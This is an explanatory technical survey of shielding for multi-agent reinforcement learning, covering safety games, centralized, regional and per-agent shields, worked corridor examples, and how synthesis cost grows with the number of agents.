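# Centralized, factored and decentralized shields for multi-agent reinforcement learning

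## Shields, and what changes when several agents learn together

A shield is a program that stops a learning agent from taking actions that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. Engineers usually compute it before training, from a model of the environment and a precise statement of the rule, and keep it running during and after training. Shielding comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems behave as specified. The theory is fairly settled for a single agent. When several agents learn in the same environment, they create problems that don't arise with one, and researchers have designed quite different shields to address them.

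In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect more reward. To learn, it must try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. A large negative reward for accidents makes them rarer but does not rule them out. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) raised the penalty for collisions between two agents on four small grid maps. With a simple algorithm in which each agent learns as if it were alone, none of the penalties they tried guaranteed collision-free runs, and on two of the maps the agents learned to give up on reaching their targets.

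The standard model for several learners is the Markov game. It has agents 1 to n and a set of states that all of them observe. When the agents move about, the joint state lists the situation of every agent. At each step all agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the tuple of these actions, a = (a¹, …, aⁿ), is the joint action. The environment then moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and each agent i receives its own reward Rⁱ(s, a, s′). With n = 1 this reduces to the Markov decision process, the usual model for a single learner.

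### From a safety rule to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; published at AAAI 2018) develops the single-agent method that the multi-agent versions build on. One of its examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in its new setting for at least three seconds after every switch.

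Such a rule is a safety specification, meaning that it says something must never happen and any violation shows up within a finite stretch of behaviour. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety specification, but "the drone eventually arrives" is not, because no finite flight proves that it never will. Engineers usually write safety specifications in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". Standard algorithms translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that updates its state according to what happens at each step. Some of these states are safe, and behaviour satisfies the specification as long as the automaton stays in them. In the tank example, the automaton has to count the seconds since the valve last switched, because the permitted settings depend on that time.

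The shield receives only a label l = f(s), because it does not need the full state s of the environment. For two robots that must not collide, the distance between them may be enough, and the label can leave out walls, goals and rewards.

The labels can leave out details of the environment only if the abstraction built on them still covers every real behaviour that matters for safety. The abstraction is a finite automaton that describes which sequences of labels and actions can occur. If it includes behaviour that never occurs, the shield restricts the agents more than necessary, but if it omits behaviour that matters for safety, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. For example, suppose two robots are side by side in a corridor, and a robot against the left wall stays put when it chooses "left". An abstraction that tracks only the distance between the robots and assumes that every move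 succeeds will predict that they stay the same distance apart when both choose "left". If one of them is against the wall, however, it stays put and the other collides with it.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield's guarantees always hold relative to its model. A shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision", but it cannot make a camera recognise the obstacle. Building the model also takes much of the work. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) note that reinforcement learning researchers have seldom used shields, which they attribute to missing software and the difficulty of modelling. Their Python library provides the software, but users still have to build the model themselves outside a family of ready-made grid environments.

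With a specification and an abstraction in hand, the designer sets up a safety game between the environment and the agent. A state of the game is a pair: where the specification automaton stands and where the abstraction stands. In each round the environment picks a label, the agent answers with an action, and the two choices fix the next game state. The environment wins if it can bring about a violation while staying within the abstraction. The winning region, W, is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. It comes out of a short calculation:

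1. Mark every game state in which a violation has already occurred.
2. Go through the unmarked states. Mark a state if the environment can pick some label after which every action leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.
4. The unmarked states form W. In game state g with label l, the shield allows exactly those actions whose next game state lies in W.

The procedure ends because the game is finite, and Könighofer and colleagues report that it runs in time linear in the size of the game graph. The procedure does not use probabilities, so a one-in-a-million event counts as much as a likely one.

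For the water tank, the game has 602 states, and the resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres can flow in while nothing flows out. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore bring the tank to the forbidden level of 100. Checking only one second ahead would not have ruled this out.

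The construction ensures that, from any state in W, the shield allows at least one action whatever label comes next. It also ensures that the shield blocks an action only if the abstraction contains some continuation in which a violation becomes unavoidable. Among all shields for the same model and specification, this one therefore leaves the most actions available, a property called permissiveness.

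Both properties hold when safety is absolute. Where some risk is unavoidable, as with sensors that occasionally fail, engineers use probabilistic shields, which tolerate a small chance of violation. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no such shield can keep every policy within a risk limit and also leave alone every policy that already respects it. In their example, two branches each offer a risky action. An agent that takes the risk in only one branch stays within a limit of 50 percent, but an agent that takes it in both is certain to reach the bad state. The shield follows a single run, which passes through only one branch, so it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other.

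### Filtering choices beforehand or replacing them afterwards

A pre-posed shield, also called a preemptive shield or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a safe one if it is unsafe. In principle, each kind can be converted into the other. Heck and colleagues show that the list of safe actions is the set of choices a post-posed shield would leave unchanged, and that adding a rule for choosing the substitute turns a list into a post-posed shield.

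The difference between pre-posed and post-posed shielding matters in practice because pre-posed shielding requires a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning, have versions that do, but integration can be awkward for algorithms without one. Post-posed shielding works with almost any agent, even one that has finished learning.

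When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the reward comes from the substitute, so it is unclear how to credit the action the agent proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the unsafe proposal or giving it the reward the substitute earned. Under either scheme, the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis train on both the executed action with its true reward and the rejected proposal with a penalty added.

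### Why several agents are a new problem

A shield for one agent can check that agent's proposed action, but with several agents, safety depends on the joint action, which no agent controls alone. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, trace collisions and deadlocks in multi-agent systems to this gap between what an agent picks and what the team does.

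ElSayed-Aly and colleagues illustrate it with a corridor one cell wide. A blue agent stands directly to the left of an orange one, and each can move left, move right or stay. Away from the walls, this is how the nine joint actions turn out:

| | Orange: left | Orange: stay | Orange: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue: left | safe | safe | safe |
| Blue: stay | collision | safe | safe |
| Blue: right | collision | collision | safe |

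Orange can move left safely if blue moves left at the same time, but otherwise they collide. Even if orange knows the current state perfectly, it cannot tell whether the move is safe, because that depends on a choice blue has not yet made.

One could allow each agent only those actions that are safe whatever the others do, but this can rule out most of the safe joint actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1, 1) is unsafe. An agent that must be safe whatever its teammate chooses has to choose 0, so only (0, 0) remains of the three safe joint actions. If the team earns its best reward from (1, 0), it can no longer get that reward.

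Adding agents also makes the game much larger. If each agent on a grid has five moves, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have nearly ten million. On a grid of 100 cells, two agents have 10,000 joint positions and four have 100 million. The marking procedure runs in time linear in the size of the game, but that size grows exponentially with the number of agents, so the running time does too. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) abandons a single shield for the whole system because of this growth.

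With several agents, learning also usually loses its convergence guarantee. For a single agent, the environment together with a fixed shield is still a Markov decision process, so an algorithm that converges without the shield also converges with it. Most multi-agent algorithms have no convergence guarantee even without a shield, because each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn. The safety guarantee does not depend on convergence, because it comes from the game and holds for any policy.

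ElSayed-Aly and colleagues were the first to apply shields computed from temporal-logic specifications to multi-agent learning. They describe their work more broadly as the first safety-constrained method for such learning, but *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) had already guaranteed safety for arbitrary learned policies of several robots. At run time, *MAMPS* simulates the next step and switches some of the agents to a backup policy if that step would lead to a state from which the backup could no longer guarantee safety. According to Brorholt and colleagues, this relies on a deterministic environment, in which a simulated step predicts the real one exactly. A shield computed in advance from a safety game does not need this assumption.

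### Three designs, and the names they go by

A centralized shield receives the label of the joint state and checks the joint action, treating the team as a single player in the safety game. Factored shields divide the state space into regions. Each shield protects whichever agents are in its region, and agents switch shields when they cross a border. A decentralized shield consists of one shield per agent, which together keep the team safe without any messages at run time. Melcer and colleagues show that a decentralized shield must be Cartesian, meaning that every combination of individually allowed actions is safe, and unambiguous, meaning that every agent can work out the shield's next internal state from its own observations. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes an intermediate design, in which each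 agent has a shield that merges with its neighbours' shields when the agents come close and splits off again when they part.

The published names do not match these designs. "Factored" and "factorised" refer to different things, although they look like two spellings of one word, and "decentralized" has at least two meanings.

| Word | Where it occurs | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| factored | ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | shields for regions |
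| decentralized | Xiao and colleagues | the same shields for regions |
| distributive | Xiao and colleagues | shields that merge and split |
| decentralized | Melcer and colleagues | one shield per agent, no messages |
| distributed | Brorholt and colleagues | one shield per agent, no messages |
| factorised | Adalat and colleagues | one shield per agent |
| local | Yang and Yoshida | one shield per agent, no messages |

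Whatever its label, a system's design can be identified by whether each shield is assigned to a place or to an agent, and whether the agents or their shields exchange information while they run.

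## Building one shield for the whole team

A centralized shield extends the single-agent construction to a team by treating each joint action as one player's move. The shield handles any coordination that safety requires, so the learning agents need no information about it. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues developed this design for agents that learn separately and may have competing goals.

### From two automata to a shield

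The designer starts with two finite automata. At each step, both read a pair (l, a), where l is the label of the current joint state and a is the joint action the team takes in it.

The environment automaton Aᵉ is the abstraction, which can be coarse. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues give the example of search-and-rescue robots. Low-resolution satellite images may show enough of the terrain to build a shield, even though they lack the detail needed to plan the robots' routes. The robots learn the rest on site. The specification automaton Aˢ comes from the temporal-logic formula, and its safe states form the set Fˢ.

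The game runs the two automata side by side. A game state is a pair g = (qᵉ, qˢ), and a round takes it to

δ(g, l, a) = (δᵉ(qᵉ, (l, a)), δˢ(qˢ, (l, a))),

where the environment picks l first and the team answers with a. To find the winning region, the solver starts with the set W₀ of all game states whose second component lies in Fˢ, and then shrinks it:

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g ∈ Wᵢ : for every label l possible in g, some joint action a gives δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ }.

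This is the single-agent marking procedure in set notation, except that a now ranges over joint actions. Using "some joint action" assumes that one decision-maker chooses all the components of a together, as a central shield can.

An implementation has to treat the words "possible in g" carefully, because ElSayed-Aly and colleagues define the safe game states through the specification automaton alone. Taken literally, their definition would let the environment present the label "collision" at any moment, regardless of what the agents did. The solver therefore has to restrict the environment to labels that Aᵉ permits, or count any other label as a win for the team.

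If the starting state lies outside the final set W, no shield exists for this rule and this abstraction, and the designer has to relax the rule or refine the model. If it lies inside, the shield is a Mealy machine, which is a finite automaton that produces an output at every step. Its states are the game states. Its input is the label together with the joint action that the agents propose, and its output is

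- λ(g, (l, a)) = a, if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W;
- λ(g, (l, a)) = ā, if not, where ā is a replacement with δ(g, l, ā) ∈ W.

The machine then moves to the game state its output leads to. Its state must reflect the actions the team took, which may differ from those the team proposed.

The set of joint actions that pass unchanged is unique. Brorholt and colleagues describe it as the union of all shields for the same rule, so an action passes if at least one of those shields would allow it. The replacement ā can usually be chosen in more than one way, and the choice matters more with several agents than with one.

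### Two rules of minimal interference, and a penalty

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues require the shield to interfere as little as possible. As in the single-agent method, it must correct only unsafe joint actions. For teams, they add the requirement that each correction change the actions of as few agents as possible.

If each of n agents has five moves, 4n replacements change exactly one agent's move. The search tries replacements that change two agents' moves only if all of these are unsafe. The designer can run this search once for every combination of game state, label and proposal and store the results, so that the shield only looks them up while the agents act. *MAMPS*, which switches some robots to a backup policy, faces a similar problem at run time. According to Brorholt and colleagues, it uses a greedy algorithm to find a group of robots that is small enough but not guaranteed to be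 the smallest.

The second rule is based only on how many agents' actions the shield changes in a single step. It doesn't account for how much a change hurts the affected agent's performance, or for what happens in later steps. Changing one agent's action now may lead the team into a state where the shield has to change three agents' actions soon after.

After a correction, the environment executes ā, and every agent receives its ordinary reward for the resulting transition. The shield also gives a penalty c, a fixed negative number, to each agent k whose action it changed (āᵏ ≠ aᵏ). ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use −1 in their corridor example, and Melcer and colleagues later used −10 in their experiments. Safety does not depend on the penalty, but without it the learner would have no sign that its proposal was bad, because the shield prevents the collision that the proposal would have caused.

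This is a post-posed shield, which suits agents that learn separately. A pre-posed shield would provide a list of safe joint actions, which is of little use to an agent that chooses only its own part of the joint action. A single learner that controls the whole team can use the list directly. Adalat and colleagues train such a learner and use its reward as an upper reference point for their decentralized method, because a central shield can allow every safe combination of actions.

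### Why the guarantee holds

Induction over time steps shows that the shield's state always lies in W. The designer has checked that the initial state is in W. Suppose the game state g at step t is in W, and the environment is in joint state s with label l = f(s). The abstraction covers the real environment, so l is possible in g, and by the definition of W at least one joint action leads back into W. The shield keeps the proposed joint action if it leads back into W and otherwise outputs one that does, so the next game state is also in W. Every state in W has a safe second component, so the specification automaton never leaves Fˢ and the team's behaviour satisfies the formula.

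ElSayed-Aly and colleagues express the safety guarantee using a projection. Every run of the shielded team corresponds to a run of the shield, and projecting that run onto its specification component gives a sequence of only safe states.

The guarantee requires that the team start inside W, that the abstraction cover the environment, and that the shield receive the correct label at every step. The environment must also carry out the exact joint action that the shield issued, with all components in the same step. A single agent meets this last condition almost automatically, but a team may not. If one robot receives its correction late, the team executes a joint action that the shield did not issue. Melcer and colleagues object to centralized shielding because it assumes instantaneous communication with a central coordinator, which many environments do not offer.

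### The corridor, worked through

The corridor of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues has six cells, numbered 1 to 6, with the blue agent in cell 3 and the orange one in cell 4. An agent earns 10 for reaching cell 1 or cell 6 and loses 1 for a collision. The label is d, blue's cell number minus orange's, so here d = −1. A joint action changes d by blue's step minus orange's step, counting left as −1 and right as +1:

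| Blue, orange | New d, starting from −1 | New d, starting from −2 |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | −1 | −2 |
| left, stay | −2 | −3 |
| left, right | −3 | −4 |
| stay, left | 0 (collision) | −1 |
| stay, stay | −1 | −2 |
| stay, right | −2 | −3 |
| right, left | 1 (the agents swap) | 0 (collision) |
| right, stay | 0 (collision) | −1 |
| right, right | −1 | −2 |

The safety formula, with □ for "always" and ¬ for "not", is

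□¬( d = 0 ∨ (d = −1 ∧ ((stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay))) ∨ … ),

where the dots stand for the mirror image of the middle clause at d = 1. The middle clause lists the three unsafe joint actions at d = −1.

If the agents propose (stay, left), the shield in the original example substitutes (stay, stay) and gives orange the penalty of −1. Replacing the proposal with (stay, right) or (left, left) would also change only one agent's action. Choosing (left, left) is harder to defend, because the shield would move blue out of orange's way and penalize it even though blue had proposed to stand still.

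In the proposal (right, left), both agents try to advance. Changing only blue's action gives (stay, left), which is unsafe, or (left, left), which is safe. Changing only orange's gives (right, stay), which is unsafe, or (right, right), which is safe. The two safe options are therefore the only minimal repairs, and the rules do not determine which one to use. In either case, one agent moves away from its goal while the other advances. The second rule excludes the more obvious repair, (stay, stay), because it changes both agents' actions.

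If an implementation always takes the first candidate in a fixed order, the same agent will give way and lose reward in every such encounter. Over many episodes, that agent will probably learn to yield and the other to push ahead. A designer who doesn't want this can alternate between the candidates or pick one at random. This doesn't affect safety, because both candidates lead back into W.

These repairs also depend on the abstraction. The repair (left, left) fails if blue is against the left wall, which a distance label does not show. If the designer covers that case by letting any move in the abstraction fail, (left, left) and (right, right) become unsafe at d = −1, and only (left, stay), (left, right), (stay, stay) and (stay, right) remain. No single change now repairs (right, left), so the shield has to change both agents' actions instead of just one.

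### What solving the game adds to the formula

If blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 5, there is one empty cell between them and d = −2. The formula has no clause for (right, left) at this distance, but the solver still detects that both agents would enter cell 4. If we ignore the walls, we can write a game state as (d, ok) while the specification automaton is in its safe state and as (d, bad) once it has left that state.

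1. W₀ contains every state of the form (d, ok).
2. In the first pass, the solver comes to (0, ok). The agents already share a cell, but the specification automaton has not yet read the label. The only possible label is d = 0, and it sends that automaton to "bad" whatever the agents do. The solver removes (0, ok).
3. In the second pass, every remaining state has an action that leads to a remaining state, since (stay, stay) always does. The solver removes nothing and stops.

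W therefore consists of all states (d, ok) with d ≠ 0. From (−2, ok), the joint action (right, left) leads to (0, ok), which is outside W, so the shield blocks it and allows the other eight joint actions. At distances of three or more, the shield allows all nine.

The result also shows that the formula is longer than necessary. At d = −1, the joint actions (stay, left) and (right, stay) lead to d = 0, so the shield would block them without separate clauses. Only the swap needs its own clause, because it takes d from −1 to 1 without passing through 0. A rule that forbade only d = 0 would let the agents walk through each other.

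Looking one step ahead was enough here because the agents can stop at any time. Suppose an agent that starts moving must move twice in the same direction before it can stop, and that blue starts in cell 1 and orange in cell 5. The joint action (right, left) takes them to cells 2 and 4, and their second moves then take both into cell 3. Checking only the next position would allow this action. One pass after removing the collision, the solver removes the state "cells 2 and 4, both committed to another move" and so blocks the action that leads to it.

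This difference should influence whether to build such a shield at all. On a grid where every agent can stop immediately, "everybody stays" is always safe, and W is the set of collision-free states. A central controller that knows the walls can then judge a joint action by computing the next positions, for any number of agents, without solving a game. Synthesis is worthwhile when agents have momentum or the rule refers to past events. In the second test environment of Melcer and colleagues, for example, two particles move on a grid, and each particle's action adds to its previous movement. The particles must neither collide nor drift more than ten units apart in either dimension. The shield's label contains only their relative position, so its internal states have to record their relative speed, which is inferred from changes in the label.

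### How fast the game grows

The smallest map in those grid experiments measures 8 by 10 cells. With 80 cells and five moves per agent, simple multiplication gives the following sizes, which are not measurements from any experiment:

| Agents | Joint positions | Joint actions | Pairs of position and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,400 | 25 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 512,000 | 125 | 64 million |
| 4 | 40,960,000 | 625 | 25.6 billion |

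Each additional agent multiplies the last column by 400. The largest map is 10 by 23 cells, so two agents have 52,900 joint positions and four have about 2.8 billion.

The table counts only positions, and the specification automaton multiplies that count by its own number of states. For collision avoidance, the automaton needs just two states, however many agents there are. But a rule such as "after each switch, an agent must keep its setting for three seconds" needs a counter for every agent. If each counter has four values, n agents multiply the number of states by 4ⁿ. A longer formula can also make the automaton larger. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, a 2026 paper on robots that learn their task rules from demonstrations, notes that for some common kinds of temporal-logic task, the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the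 formula.

This growth soon became a problem in the published experiments. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built their shields with Slugs, a program that solves such games, on a computer with 16 GB of memory. Each shield they obtained took less than two minutes to synthesize, but they could not synthesize a centralized shield for more than two agents on any of their four grid maps. For their environments with four agents, they used only regional shields. Agents on those maps can stop instantly, which makes collisions fairly easy to avoid, so the limit came from the general method.

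Melcer and colleagues also stayed with two agents. For their grid maps, the solver produced a shield with 71,130 states in about five minutes on a laptop. The shield for the particles with momentum had 170,348 states. These shields are quite permissive. Of the 25 joint actions, the grid shield allows 23.30 on average and the particle shield 21.67. But these averages are taken over the states of the shield, and the agents are probably far apart in most of those states, so the averages are a poor measure of how much freedom the agents have left when they meet.

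### What compact representations save

Using relative positions as labels is the easiest saving. Two agents on the 8 by 10 map have 6,400 joint positions but only 15 × 19 = 285 relative ones. One shield then also serves every map with the same movement rules, and Melcer and colleagues used a single shield for all four of theirs. The advantage shrinks as the team grows, however. The number of arrangements of n agents that differ by more than a shift of the whole group is (8ⁿ − 7ⁿ) × (10ⁿ − 9ⁿ):

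| Agents | Joint positions | Relative arrangements | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,400 | 285 | 22-fold |
| 3 | 512,000 | 45,799 | 11-fold |
| 4 | 40,960,000 | 5,829,105 | 7-fold |

A larger group fills more of the map and leaves less room to shift it, so there are fewer duplicates to merge.

If the agents are interchangeable, the designer can also ignore which agent is in which cell. Four agents in different cells of the map then have 1,581,580 possible arrangements. This shrinks the number of arrangements by at most a factor of the number of ways to order the team, which is 24 for four agents. There is no saving if the agents move differently or follow different rules.

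Removing duplicate and unreachable states makes the finished shield much smaller. The grid shield had 71,130 states, more than the number of joint positions on even the largest map, so many of them must have been redundant. After the clean-up, each label occurred in only one state, so the shield had no more states than labels. If the labels are exactly the 855 relative positions on the largest map, the shield shrank by a factor of more than 80. Because the clean-up happens after the solver has finished, it reduces what the agents have to store but not the time or memory that synthesis takes.

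Symbolic computation reduces the time and memory that synthesis takes. The solver stores a set of states as a binary decision diagram instead of a list. The diagram is a graph of yes-or-no tests on the bits that encode a state, with identical branches merged. Seven bits are enough to number 80 cells, so 28 bits encode the positions of four agents, and one diagram can represent a set of millions of joint positions. The solver shrinks W by operating on whole diagrams.

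The size of a diagram depends on the set it represents and the order of its tests. For example, a diagram for the condition that two agents are in different cells needs a few nodes per bit if it tests the first bit of both agents, then the second bit of both, and so on. If it tests all of one agent's bits before the other's, it needs a separate branch for each of the 80 cells.

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* recommends binary decision diagrams for games with several moving agents, where the abstraction becomes computationally demanding. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) describes a shielding tool whose underlying software can run the diagram operations on several processor cores in parallel. Slugs, the solver behind the two-agent shields, already uses binary decision diagrams, so the failure beyond two agents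 occurred despite symbolic computation. Using more cores divides the running time by at most the number of cores, while adding one agent can multiply it by hundreds.

No representation can prevent exponential growth in every case. By a standard result in complexity theory, deciding who wins a safety game from a compact description, such as a list of components and their rules, is complete for exponential time, so every algorithm takes exponentially long on some inputs. Many real teams are easier than the worst case, and a joint shield can be wasteful for them. For example, a team might work in three separate corridors like the one above, with two agents and 11 possible distances, from −5 to 5, in each. A single shield for all six agents has to distinguish 11³ = 1,331 combinations, even though the corridors don't affect one another. Three separate shields would need 33 distances in total.

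### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has reduced the computation needed for synthesis mostly by addressing sources of growth other than the number of agents. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) deal with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the first three derivatives of position. A limit on the k-th derivative concerns k + 1 successive states, and the obvious construction plays the game on sequences of that length. They prove that sequences of length k are enough and that shorter ones are not. For a speed limit, where k is 1, the game can be played on single states instead of pairs. With two agents on the 80-cell map, this would replace up to 41 million pairs of joint positions with 6,400 joint positions.

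They also solve layered rules in order. The solver handles the speed limit first, discards every sequence that already loses, and then handles acceleration. Their experiments confirm that both steps substantially reduce the computation needed for synthesis. However, the method is for a single controller. A designer could treat a team as that controller, but the number of joint positions would still be multiplied by 80 with each added agent.

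*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* limits the game to what a robot can currently see. The shield treats the edge of the visible region as a barrier, and a new shield replaces the old one as the robot moves. The old shield must allow only actions that lead to a state the new one can handle. The size of each game therefore depends on the robot's range of vision rather than the size of the map.

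The newest methods for decentralized shields still use the joint state space to construct them. Adalat and colleagues certify their per-agent shields on the product of the full state set and one automaton per agent. Yang and Yoshida first build a global machine whose states record sets of joint states, and then derive the local shields from it. There can be exponentially many of these sets.

Both groups handled three agents, but on small maps. The default version of one environment in Adalat and colleagues has three agents on a 7 by 4 grid, which makes 21,952 joint positions before counting doors and pressure plates. Yang and Yoshida tested two and three agents on grids of up to 5 by 5 cells, or at most 15,625 joint positions. Both totals fall between those for two agents on the smallest and largest of the earlier maps. Three agents on the smallest of those maps would have 512,000 joint positions.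 So a designer can include a third agent if the map is small enough.

A more radical remedy is to divide the state space into pieces and compute a partial shield for each. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, do this for a single agent that is unsure where it is. Each piece also includes the states just across its border, and the agent may take only actions that all the partial shields allow.

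In a maze environment with 257 states, shield synthesis took 6,314 seconds for the whole model and 1,504 seconds when the model was split into pieces. With 401 states, synthesis for the whole model exceeded the time limit, while synthesis in pieces took 1,605 seconds. On the smallest maze, with 37 states, splitting the model increased the time from one second to two.

In environments where the paper's table of synthesis times gives both model sizes, the largest model solved in pieces is at most about five times the size of the largest one solved whole (49,235 states against 9,690, in an environment where the agent must intercept a robot). This is a smaller increase than the paper's claim of environments two orders of magnitude larger than before.

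Cutting the game into pieces also adds a requirement that a single game does not have. The partial shields together keep the agent out of forbidden states, but they must also always leave it an action. Each shield therefore has to handle every state in which the agent might enter from a neighbouring piece, so Carr and colleagues add the neighbouring states to each piece's possible starting states. With a team, a shield must also account for agents already in its piece when another tries to enter.

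## Dividing the joint shield by region

The joint game becomes too large because it tracks every agent over the whole map. Factored shields replace it with a separate, smaller game for each region. In the method of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, the designer uses knowledge of the map to draw the regions by hand and computes all the shields before training starts.

A regional game works like the joint one, except that an agent's position is either a cell of the region or "outside". It also has two extra actions, "join" for any move that takes an agent into the region and "leave" for any move that takes one out.

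### What happens in each step

The algorithm takes the joint state and the joint action that the agents propose. It also needs a default action b that is always safe, such as "stay", and a penalty c. It then runs through three phases before any agent moves:

1. Assignment: the algorithm finds the region each agent is in. If the agent's proposed move would keep it there, only that region's shield receives the move. If the move may take the agent across a border, the old region's shield receives it as "leave" and the new region's shield receives it as "join".
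2. Checking: each shield collects the actions of all agents assigned to it, including the join and leave requests, and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.
3. Reconciliation: for each agent that wants to cross, the algorithm compares the two shields' answers. If both "leave" and "join" have survived, the agent makes its original move. Otherwise it takes the default action b.

An agent whose final action differs from its proposal receives the penalty c, as with a centralized shield.

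### A border crossing in the corridor

Suppose the six-cell corridor has a west shield for cells 1 to 3 and an east shield for cells 4 to 6. Blue is in cell 3 and proposes to stay. Orange is in cell 4 and proposes to move left.

| | Blue (cell 3, "stay") | Orange (cell 4, "left") |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | west: stay | east: leave; west: join |
| West shield's answer | stay | stay, so it refuses "join" |
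| East shield's answer | none | leave, so it accepts |
| Reconciliation | stay | stay, with a penalty |

The west shield rejects orange's move because both agents would end up in cell 3. The east shield accepts it because orange is its only agent. Since the shields disagree, orange takes the default action and stays in cell 4. The centralized shield would produce the same outcome here. If blue had proposed "left", it would have moved out of cell 3, both shields would have accepted orange's move, and orange would have crossed.

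This procedure requires communication at every step. Each agent must send its position and proposed action to its region's shield, and an agent that wants to cross must also send them to the shield on the other side. A shield cannot produce its output until it receives reports from all its agents. Some component must then combine the two shields' outputs for each crossing agent and send the agent the result.

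The published algorithm does all of this in one program that reads the whole joint state and joint action. A designer could run the shields on separate computers, because a shield needs no information about agents far from its region. But neighbouring shields would still have to exchange messages within a single step, so Melcer and colleagues still class the method as centralized, even though dividing the map makes the shields easier to compute.

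### Why each shield must allow for a refused exit

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues argue case by case that the shields keep the team safe. If no agent tries to cross a border, each shield outputs a safe joint action for its own agents, and together these actions are safe for the team. If an agent tries to cross and both shields accept, the move violates neither region's rule. If the new region's shield rejects the move, the agent takes the default action in its old region. This is safe because the designer built the old region's shield to allow for a rejection.

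Adding a third agent, green, in cell 5 shows why the shield has to allow for this. Blue stays in cell 3, while orange, in cell 4, and green both propose "left". The east shield receives "leave" from orange and "left" from green. If it let green enter cell 4 at once, green would run into orange, because the west shield blocks orange from entering blue's cell. The east shield must therefore hold green back until orange has gone.

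Let B be the set of agents that send a join or leave request to shield i, and let Wᵢ be that shield's winning region. In general, the shield may approve a joint action only if the next game state lies in Wᵢ no matter which agents in B end up taking the default action. With k requests, that makes 2ᵏ cases. Under this condition, a refusal at one border cannot make an approval elsewhere unsafe, so one round of reconciliation is enough.

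The published argument covers the case where the new region's shield blocks an agent's entry, but not the case where the new region's shield allows the entry and the old region's shield then blocks the exit. This omission is harmless for collision avoidance, because an agent that fails to arrive only leaves a cell empty. It would matter for a rule such as "this region must never be unattended", because another agent might leave the region expecting a replacement that doesn't arrive. The condition above covers both cases.

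Allowing for refusals slows the agents down. A centralized shield can let a line of agents advance together, each entering the cell that the one ahead has just left. With regional shields, the line has to open a gap at every border. Xiao and colleagues illustrate this with two agents moving in the same direction. The rear agent's move is safe, but the shield rejects it because it has no information about whether the next region will admit the agent in front. They call the resulting delay coordination overhead, and their shields avoid it by merging when agents come close.

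The argument also depends on being able to split the safety rule by region. "No two agents may share a cell" can be split because each cell belongs to exactly one region. But if the rule is "Agents must keep an empty cell between them", two agents in different regions can break it without either shield detecting a violation. This happens when blue is in cell 3 and orange is in cell 4, because each shield has only one agent in its region. To enforce such a rule, the designer would have to let the regions overlap or include the nearest cells of the neighbouring region in each shield's label. A limit on how many agents may move at once across the whole map could not be split by region at all.

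### Swaps and corners

Suppose blue, in cell 3, and orange, in cell 4, both try to advance, which would swap their places across the border. As in the joint game, a rule that only forbids shared cells wouldn't prevent this collision. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues don't discuss this case.

Allowing for refused exits solves this problem too. Blue might have to remain in cell 3, so the west shield cannot admit orange. For the same reason, the east shield cannot admit blue. Both agents stay where they are and each receive a penalty. Each shield has changed only one agent's action, but together they have changed two, and a centralized shield could have repaired the same proposal by changing one. The rule of changing as few agents' actions as possible therefore holds within each region but not for the whole team.

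Some safe manoeuvres become impossible for the same reason. Suppose four regions meet at a point and each of the four cells around that point holds an agent. If all four agents move clockwise at once, they don't collide, so a centralized shield could allow the moves. Regional shields block all four, because each agent would enter a cell whose occupant might have to stay.

Corners also raise a safety problem. The published algorithm stores at most two shields per agent. That is enough if agents move only up, down, left or right and always end up where they intend, because such a move crosses at most one border. If agents can move diagonally, one might go from the north-west region to the south-east while another goes from the north-east to the south-west. Their paths cross at the corner, but the first agent's requests go to the north-west and south-east shields, and the second agent's go to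 the north-east and south-west shields. No shield handles both agents, so all four accept.

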